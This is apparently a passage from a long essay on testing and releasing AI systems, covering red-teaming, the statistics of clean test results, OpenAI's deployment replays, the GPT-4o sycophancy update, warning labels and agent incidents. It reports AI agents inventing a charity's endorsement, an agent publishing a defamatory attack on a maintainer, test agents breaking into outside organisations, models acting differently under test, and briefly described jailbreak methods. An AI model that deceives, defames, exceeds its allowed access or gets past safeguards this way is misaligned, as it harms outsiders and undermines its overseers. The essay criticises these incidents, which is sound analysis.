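The people who get access first are rarely typical users. Google's cybersecurity experts know what a model can get wrong, and most of them want to help. They can judge Argon's hacking skills well, but their tests reveal little about how a lonely teenager or a novice diver would use the model.

Suppose the fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses affects only novice divers, who make up 1% of users, and harms them once in every 100 uses. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten novice divers, whose 200 uses should produce about 2 harms, the same as before. A trial with 1,000 security experts might include no novice divers, and so could run for a year without the fault harming anyone.

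Developers can reduce this problem by choosing each group for what it can reveal. Experts can look for dangerous capabilities, paid testers can behave like hostile users, and people picked at random from a waiting list can show how ordinary people use the system. This sample will still miss people who would never join a waiting list for a new chatbot, and children shouldn't be in an early trial. Developers have to rely on testing before groups like these get access and on watching closely when they first do. If experts find no problems in a trial, that justifies a modest expansion but is little evidence of how a launch to everyone would go.

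### Weights that nobody can recall

A graded release also assumes that the developer can go back a step. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, and Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to them. No government could have suspended access to a model that people had already downloaded. According to the Partnership on AI's guidance, after an open release the original developers effectively can't shut down systems that others have built with the weights.

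The usual reply is that a developer can host a model first, widen access in steps, and publish the weights only after a long period of public use. This gives the developer evidence about ordinary faults, but less about deliberate misuse, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer would have to try removing them itself before publishing the weights, which the Partnership recommends even for narrow models.

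Approving each person who downloads a model does not reliably keep it from spreading further. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on 4chan. A leak like that matters little if the model can do no serious harm, but if it can find unknown security flaws, the developer should finish the tests for a fully public release before sending the weights to the first approved researcher.

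## What testing can show before release

Some faults appear only when the public uses a system, and the arguments for lighter testing and gradual release both depend on this. But developers can find many other faults before release, and simple arithmetic gives a rough limit on what their testing can find.

### How red-teaming works

Developers rely mostly on red-teaming to find problems that benchmarks miss. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how the team works.

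The team first chooses which harms to look for. It starts with a harm that could affect real people and works backwards to the ways of causing it, because starting from a known attack is less likely to reveal a problem that matters. The choice depends on what the system can do and where people will use it, whether or not the release is an experiment. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, can't follow harmful instructions hidden in it, so testing for that would waste time. A model needs more scrutiny when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories.

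Developers have to choose who tests a system and which version they test. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI has used outside testers since DALL·E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4 it gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL·E 3 it was more interested in people who knew about misinformation and bias. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and testing a later one shows what still gets past the safeguards. Testers can't try exactly what users will get before release, because only the released system has all its monitoring and enforcement. This is a point in favour of learning from public use, though a nearly finished version is usually close to the released one.

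The testers then attack the system, often by simple means. Microsoft's team found that one model usually refused a typed request for illegal content but often complied when the same request was written across an image. OpenAI's testers got past DALL·E's filter against sexual images by describing things that merely looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Other testers found that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which few people would have predicted.

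Red-teamers also pose as ordinary users. Microsoft's team has held long conversations with a chatbot while pretending to be depressed or bereaved. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

After sending prompts to a system, testers must score its replies. Microsoft's software generates variations of a prompt, sends them in bulk and has another model judge the replies. This works well for spotting hate speech, but Microsoft's testers need human specialists for medicine or weapons. They also need to repeat prompts, because the same prompt can produce different answers. To check an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt (such as one about a secretary and a boss) 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

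Finally, the developer fixes the faults and tests again. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes several rounds of this process for a family of small language models. The red team attacked each candidate, other staff trained the model on examples based on the findings, and the red team attacked it again. Afterwards the models gave on average 75% fewer harmful responses to a set of the red team's prompts. That figure probably overstates the effect on attacks nobody had tried, because Microsoft had trained the models partly on what the red team found. Testers could still get hate speech and fake news out of a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, by drawing it into role-play over several messages.

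Safety fixes can also make a model refuse harmless requests. One Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark but also 26% of the harmless ones, so retesting has to include ordinary questions. OpenAI turns some of its red-teamers' prompts into automated tests that it can easily repeat on later versions.

Red-teaming on this scale is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford it. Its findings also go out of date when the model changes. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) consider red-teaming useful but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft's team would probably agree, since it says it aims to make attacks more costly and expects never to finish. Announcing that a model has been red-teamed therefore tells the public very little unless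 the developer also says who attacked what, for how long, and what they found.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run *n* independent tests of a system and observe no harm. If the system's true harm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is larger than 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

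Doctors have long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues told surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

If an AI system handles 500 test prompts without a fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on its fault rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. The same test would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses about 95% of the time, since 0.9999^500 is about 0.95. In a release with 20 million uses, that fault would harm about 2,000 people. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a fault.

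The rule also applies to parts of a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that researchers can use it for separate age or gender groups. If 50 of the 500 prompts are about health, finding no harmful answers among them bounds the harm rate for health questions at only about 6%. A developer that has tested many prompts in total may therefore know very little about the users it should worry about most.

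### Which harm rates a benchmark can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, extends this reasoning to the benchmarks that developers actually use. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight she reviewed has 2,100. Her figures give the chance that a system with a given harm rate gets through a test without a single failure:

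| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90.5% | 37% |

Existing benchmarks are good at catching common faults but nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur wrote partly to answer critics who dismiss benchmarks altogether, and her case is strong for common faults.

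She also calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's beliefs. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. By her formula, 520 clean prompts cut the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts it only to about 44%.

Adding prompts to a benchmark helps only up to a point. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts on one kind of harm, a clean benchmark can't halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has good measurements of how rare any particular danger is, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that any of them is that rare. If one is, she thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for a different kind of evidence.

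The calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others in its family. In one of Kaur's examples, with families of 25 and a modest correlation within each, 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. The upper bound would then rise from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

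The test prompts must also resemble what people will ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising because the benchmarks were built to imitate attackers, and she had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. But developers cannot use a clean result on such a test to put an upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use unless they can show how the two are related.

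Skilled red-teamers can overcome some of these limits. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one only 10% of the time, one failed campaign against a new model is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts on a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses. Kaur's percentages are hypothetical, and real teams may be much worse at telling the two kinds of model apart. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones provides less evidence in five campaigns than the first team does in one. To know which sort of team it has, a developer must first measure how often the team breaks a model known to have the fault. It also needs a similar test on an acceptable model, which is harder to arrange. A hundred related attempts by one expert count as one campaign, not a hundred independent tests.

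The advantage of skilled testers is clearest with faults that are rare in ordinary use but easy to produce on purpose. Tay's "repeat after me" function was one such fault, since a random sample of friendly conversations might have missed it. When a developer says that a fault was too rare to find, it's therefore worth asking whether it was also rare for people who were trying to produce it.

### How well OpenAI's replays predict public use

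Replaying old conversations avoids the problem of unrealistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of OpenAI's attempts to do this. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, some to make forecasts and others to test them. A grading model checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools.

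The easiest question to answer is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. The team compared the replays with OpenAI's older method, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older method in 7 (54%). Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content. It found none in either the old or the new model, so it predicted no change, but the rate in public use rose or fell severalfold. This is another case in which finding no examples of a rare fault gave little information about its true rate.

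Before the release of GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that replays would predict the rates of misbehaviour better than the simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The results didn't support it. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. They tended to be the more accurate method when a rate had changed a lot, but not when it hadn't. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the replays had predicted 198. This still makes them useful, because developers most need a warning when a rate is about to change.

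The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for passing off a calculation as a web search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it has since dealt with the main one it suspects. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, but developers usually discover such differences by comparing forecasts with what happened after a release.

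OpenAI recorded its first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, but the main results use a revised set that it filed in April 2026, more than a month later. The revised forecasts therefore weren't strictly made before release, though nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the revision. The team also corrected mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One correction improved the older method's results, so the team doesn't treat its statistical win over that method as confirmed.

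The method has gaps that better software wouldn't close. The replays left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. They tested one reply at a time, so they couldn't show how a person and a model might affect each other over weeks. Calculator hacking, the one new fault they would have caught in advance, was fairly common, so nobody knows how many subtler faults they would miss.

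One advantage of replays over most tests is that they look like real use. Models can often recognise an ordinary test and may behave differently in one.

### Systems with no earlier users

OpenAI could replay conversations with GPT-5.2 to test GPT-5.4 because people used the two in much the same way. The developer of a new kind of chatbot would have to use public data such as WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older OpenAI models. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their predictions of which of two models would misbehave more in a given way were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

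The test data estimated most rates of unwanted behaviour to within a factor of three. A university lab could use such data to learn that its chatbot invents facts about once in 300 replies and produces hate speech about once in 3,000. The lab couldn't rely on the data to show that version two is safer than version one, because they are only a weak signal of such changes. Outsiders also usually can't read a commercial model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to spot deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

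The gap between testing and real use is wider for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a developer can't safely run an untested agent on real accounts to find out. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the second model had the original session, a copy of the code and a store of past tool responses. Few startups have records like these. A company launching the first agent to manage people's bank accounts would have to simulate both the customers and the bank without them.

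The strongest argument for public exposure is that testers can't know what thousands of strangers will want from a system unlike any before it. A closed trial with a few hundred volunteers can begin to show how people use it. The developer can replay the volunteers' conversations with the next version before letting in more people. If some volunteers use the bot as a therapist, the red team can pretend to be patients. The developer would discover more uses by launching to a million people, but would probably find the most common ones in the trial.

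### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, even though ChatGPT was a finished commercial product with a huge record of earlier use. The model flattered users and, as OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

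OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others the old. The results of the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

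OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Nobody therefore had a measurement to weigh against the update's good results. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to go ahead, which it later called "the wrong call".

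OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday it was clear that the model encouraged users too much. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The quick response limited the harm, but a great many people had already used the model for several days.

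OpenAI's careful tests missed a fault that users noticed over a weekend, but this doesn't show that only the public finds the important faults. OpenAI knew about this kind of fault and could have tested for it with little effort. A tester could have written a few hundred messages in which someone proposes quitting their medication or sending an angry letter to their boss, and counted how often the old and new versions of the model encouraged them. Microsoft's red team had published its method of posing as distressed users three months earlier.

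The user trial failed because people tend to like being agreed with, so a test that measures approval can give a sycophantic model a better score than an honest one. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it believes this made the model more agreeable. The trial therefore measured something close to what had caused the problem. A trial with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this flaw.

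OpenAI did try the update on a small group first, which is a problem for people who want the amount of testing to depend on how many people a system reaches. A small trial protects the public only if the developer measures the harm it fears and someone reads enough conversations to notice harms that nobody is measuring. The expert testers had done something like that reading. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics are good. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback, which may be more detailed than a thumbs-up.

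### Whether the limits of testing excuse less of it

A developer should catch any serious fault that its own rules already name, as OpenAI's rules named sycophancy, or that a hostile tester can produce on demand. It should also catch most faults that affect more than about one in 1,000 ordinary uses. That takes around 3,000 realistic prompts, which even a university lab can run on a small model. Grading the responses takes more work, but a second model can do much of it for simple kinds of harm.

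Testing before release will still miss several kinds of fault. Tests of a practical size can't rule out harms that occur once in 100,000 uses, unless a skilled attacker can trigger them deliberately. Tests of single replies can't show whether someone will become dependent on a chatbot over six months. Tests also don't cover uses that nobody has imagined.

Developers who cite these limits as a reason to test less are usually responding to complaints about faults that testing could have caught. A few hostile testers could probably have found Tay's repeated insults, Google's employees did find Bard's diving advice, and OpenAI's testers partly noticed GPT-4o's flattery. Hindsight makes faults look easier to find than they were, and people may remember these cases partly because the mistakes were so plain. Still, it would be hard to name a famous failure of a public chatbot that a determined team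 could not have found before release.

These limits give developers a reason to stop testing at some point. Running 30,000 prompts without a failure, rather than 3,000, lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but costs about ten times as much. The extra testing is worth paying for if one failure could empty a bank account, but probably not if the worst likely result is a rude poem.

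## What users agree to and what outsiders bear

Testing before release always misses some faults, so the first people to encounter a new system face a risk. Developers often assume that users accept this risk when they try something labelled "experimental". That is doubtful for many users, and it can't be true of people who never chose to try the system, such as strangers who get emails from somebody else's AI agent.

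### What users learn from a label

Users learn very little of the information they need to give informed consent from the word "experimental". Someone who opened Google's Bard in March 2023 could see that it was unfinished, but not that Google's staff had complained about its advice on scuba diving.

Meta came closer to informed consent with BlenderBot 3, because users had to acknowledge a warning before using it. They knew what kind of risk they were accepting, but not how large it was. Meta had run safety tests and could have put the main result on the sign-up page.

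Developers don't need full consent for every demo, just as a shop doesn't need it to sell a kettle. Labeling a demo as an experiment could still be useful if it made people more careful.

### Experiments with warnings

Researchers have very little evidence about the labels "beta", "experiment" and "research preview". They have mostly tested warnings that a chatbot is an AI or that it tends to make a particular mistake. A specific warning should work better than a vague label because readers know what to look out for, so these studies probably overstate how well developers' labels work.

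Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. One group saw no warning, and the other three each saw a different banner throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

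Simply telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in the chatbot (roughly, whether they thought it honest and well-meaning), by 0.18 standard deviations. But people who read this warning were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship, and the longest warning did no better.

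These null results are less conclusive than they sound. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the flattery warning's effect on people's belief that they were right runs from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03, so the warning may have had a small benefit but almost certainly not a large one.

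A reminder to check the answer did somewhat better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 American crowdworkers. They answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated the number of objects in a picture. They then saw a chatbot's advice, which was good about half the time, and could change their answers. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group was better at telling when to follow the advice. On the estimates, the group followed the advice less but was no better at telling good advice from bad.

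Even on the logic questions, the reminder didn't make final answers significantly more accurate. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it. The researchers also warned that the reminder's benefit might fade, because people learn to ignore a message that appears every time. Their experiment took about ten minutes, whereas many people use chatbots every day.

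*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, is more critical of the same experiment. It notes that the aids generally failed to improve people's judgment of when to rely on the chatbot, and that some participants grew more confident after relying on it wrongly. The review also describes a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or visibly contradicted itself. This suggests that people make better use of clues in a particular answer than of a warning about all answers.

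Some evidence also suggests that praise affects expectations more easily than criticism does. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that calling a product "AI-assisted" could raise people's expectations without helping them perform better. It also cites an earlier study in which negative descriptions of a sham AI failed to lower expectations. If this holds more widely, people who read the label "AI experiment" may respond more to "AI" than to "experiment".

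Watching a few dozen users may be enough to show whether they notice a label, but showing whether the label protects them would take a much bigger study. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited about 700 people for each group to detect an effect of 0.15. Few small labs could afford that, but a large company that cites its label as a safeguard could.

### Who gets the blame

Warnings may also affect whom people blame when something goes wrong. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative behaviour by chatbots, and some participants felt that companies used disclaimers to deflect responsibility. One said that a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". Participants also often blamed the software. In a scenario about a chatbot with opaque reasoning, 13 blamed the chatbot, 11 the company and 2 the user.

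Blaming an AI for harm can shift fault to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors scenarios such as a scammer faking a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. They were then told that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company.

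Neither study compared people who had seen a label with people who hadn't. Nobody seems to have tested whether jurors would put all the blame on someone who ignored an "experimental" banner, though they might well do so. Who pays depends partly on the law, whatever jurors think.

### Children and people in distress

Consent is weakest for the people who most need protection. To enrol a child, medical researchers normally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. When a chatbot asks visitors to confirm that they are adults and a 12-year-old clicks "yes", the developer obtains neither.

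Ibrahim and colleagues report that lawmakers have taken an interest in warning labels for AI, especially to protect minors. In their own study, a plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on adults recruited from a research platform, about 60% of whom were between 25 and 44. It would be surprising if the same statement did much for teenagers.

People in distress may understand a warning and still be unable to act on it. In the same experiment, the warnings didn't reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and those feelings are probably a large part of why a lonely person keeps talking to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people accept that others are vulnerable to flattery but doubt that they are themselves. Someone with an eating disorder who asks a chatbot to celebrate going hungry is looking for agreement, so a banner saying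 that the chatbot tends to agree would do little to deter them.

For these users, developers should change how the system behaves. Before the release, they can have testers pose as people in crisis, as Microsoft's red team has done, and fix what the testers find. They can also check ages with something more reliable than a tick box. Both take more work than writing a label, and small groups may find reliable age checks too expensive. Those groups should at least avoid building their demo around the subjects that could do the most harm to a child or a person in crisis.

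### AI Village's emails

Users at least see the "experimental" label, but the people in the next two cases had no part in the experiments until an AI agent contacted them or wrote about them.

AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, an American nonprofit. Since April 2025, Sage has given AI agents their own computers, email accounts and open-ended goals, and anyone can watch them online. The project began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

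During two weeks of 2025, four of the agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The project's own account, Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Most of the 300 contained false statements. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International had turned it down. One agent told the others that the refusal counted as "social proof". The agents then claimed in emails to other charities that Heifer had validated the tool, and eventually that Heifer was deploying it globally.

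Those emails wasted a little of the recipients' time, but they also misused Heifer's name. If another charity had believed them, it might have adopted an unproven tool because of an endorsement Heifer never gave.

On 25 December, Sage set the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Several took this to mean writing thank-you notes to strangers. One, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found Rob Pike's email address in the public record of a code change and sent him six paragraphs of praise. Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, posted that he couldn't "remember the last time [he] was this angry". It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes AI Village's summary, which mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum.

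The email to Pike did end with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system and that all conversations with it were public by default. But he was already part of the experiment by the time he could read it, and if he had written back to complain, the project would have published his complaint by default.

Simon Willison, a programmer who reconstructed the incident from the project's logs, criticised it in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025). He argued that the real problem was letting agents write to strangers "without any human review". He thought Sage's account of the earlier emails missed this by dwelling on their mistakes, which agents will obviously make. He also objected to signing the emails "Claude Opus 4.5", since some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

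Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, replied that Sage wanted to know how well agents could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which they couldn't do without contacting people. He said the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently and that the time they had wasted was probably "pretty minimal". He conceded that Sage should have acted sooner, when the agents began writing to charities.

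Binksmith was probably right about the wasted time, and an agent that can't contact anyone can't organise much of an event. But Sage had published its account of the charity emails more than a month before Christmas, so it knew what the agents were likely to do with an email account and a vague goal. The main finding, that the agents made up endorsements, hardly depended on delivering the emails, most of which never arrived. Sage could have diverted all outgoing mail to its own inbox and still learned almost as much. It would have lost real replies such as Heifer's, though a staff member could have played the part of a charity.

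Sage first instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison thought this a poor substitute for disabling their accounts until he realised that an agent with a browser could open a new account elsewhere. AI Village says an agent must now submit the recipient and the message to staff before contacting a real person, and staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. The agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it. They can still answer people who write to them first.

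### The MJ Rathbun agent

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib, had a worse experience in February 2026. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. When Shambaugh closed the proposal, the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Larson (2026) notes in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the agent's side had not respected matplotlib's published policy on contributions made with AI.

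Shambaugh investigated the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The attack was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. GitHub's records show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether a person had told the software to attack him.

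The rest comes mainly from someone who later came forward anonymously as the agent's operator, and nobody has been able to verify it. The operator said they set up the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and thought of it as "a kind of social experiment". They used OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, and switched between AI models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. They said they didn't order the attack or read it beforehand, and that they rarely sent the agent more than a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional".

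The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an "asshole". The last instruction evidently didn't prevent the agent from behaving badly.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are personal estimates, but he gave evidence for each. For instance, the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. But the operator had reason to play down their own part and could have made up the personality file.

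It made little difference to Shambaugh which was true. He hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment and didn't learn about it until after the attack. The operator let the agent run for six more days and never explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

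The harm also spread when Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site later retracted the article and apologised. Shambaugh coped fairly well because he already understood such agents, had removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had hours free that day to write a reply. He warned that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

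### Tests that reach outsiders

Sage and the anonymous operator both deliberately released their agents onto the internet. Agents that laboratories meant to contain have also affected outsiders. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that agents under test at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reached outside organisations' systems in 2026. Lawyers disagree about how far EU regulators' powers extend to models still in testing.

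Anthropic's review found three affected organisations. Two of them told the company they hadn't previously detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. People who don't know about an experiment can't complain about it or protect themselves from it, and these outsiders depended entirely on the experimenter to tell them.

These incidents complicate the dispute over how much testing a release needs. Most people who argue for more testing assume that tests are safe and that danger begins with the release. That is nearly always true for a chatbot that can only talk to its testers, but a test of a capable agent can do as much damage as a release. Asking for more tests without asking how the developer will contain them could therefore increase the risk to outsiders. Developers still shouldn't test such agents less, because an untested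 agent would reach the same outsiders later and in greater numbers. But a test of a dangerous ability itself requires safety measures and, if it could affect people outside the company, some review beforehand.

### What medical researchers owe bystanders

Medical research can also harm people who never agreed to take part. A volunteer in a vaccine trial may infect a partner, and a patient who stops taking a psychiatric drug for a study may become dangerous to their family. The Common Rule requires review boards to minimise the risks to research subjects and weigh them against the benefits, but imposes no comparable duty towards anyone else.

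Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, drew attention to this gap in a 2005 article, *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders*. He later served on an expert panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The volunteers could consent, but their sexual partners might catch the virus without knowing about the trial, and Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. The panel concluded that the trial would not yet be valuable enough to justify the risks. In a 2018 article in *Science*, Kimmelman, Seema Shah and other panel members proposed that such trials first undergo a new kind of review for risks to bystanders.

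The case shows why the value of an experiment matters more when it affects bystanders. Volunteers may take a risk for a fairly pointless study because the risk is their own, but bystanders haven't made that choice. The researchers therefore have to justify the risk to bystanders by what everyone stands to gain, and show that there is no safer way to gain it.

AI Village does moderately well by this standard. It taught the public something useful about how agents behave, and the harm was mostly annoyance, though Sage could easily have avoided nearly all of it and failed to. The MJ Rathbun experiment does badly. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software but doesn't seem to have planned how to measure this, and the harm to Shambaugh's reputation was large compared with the benefit of satisfying one person's curiosity. Laboratories' tests of hacking ability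 have the strongest justification of the three, since a developer that skips them may release a dangerous model without knowing it, but this doesn't justify weak containment during the tests.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a virus passes mostly to people near the volunteer, whom researchers can often identify and warn, while an AI agent can write to anyone with an email address. Asking strangers for permission doesn't solve this, because the request would itself be an unsolicited email. The closest equivalent to bystander consent is probably a list of people and organisations who have volunteered in advance to hear from AI agents.

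### Whether every technology does this

A defender of these experiments could object that all technology puts strangers at some risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with cars, and companies launch new vans without a public vote. Computing experiments have imposed on strangers before, too. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that Pike himself helped create an early case. More than four decades ago, he designed a program that posted scrambled text to an online discussion group for single people under the name Mark V. Shaney, and many readers thought it was a person.

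This objection defeats the strictest view, that nobody may expose a stranger to any risk without consent. That rule would forbid cars and probably email. The objection also suggests some tolerance for small experiments. Pike's program, for example, seems to have done little worse than puzzle people.

Society accepts the risk from cars partly because drivers need licences, insurance and number plates, and because most pedestrians also benefit from road transport. That acceptance doesn't excuse risks that an experimenter could easily have avoided. The operator of MJ Rathbun had no equivalent of a number plate, and Shambaugh got nothing from the experiment except a proposed change that his project's policy had already ruled out.

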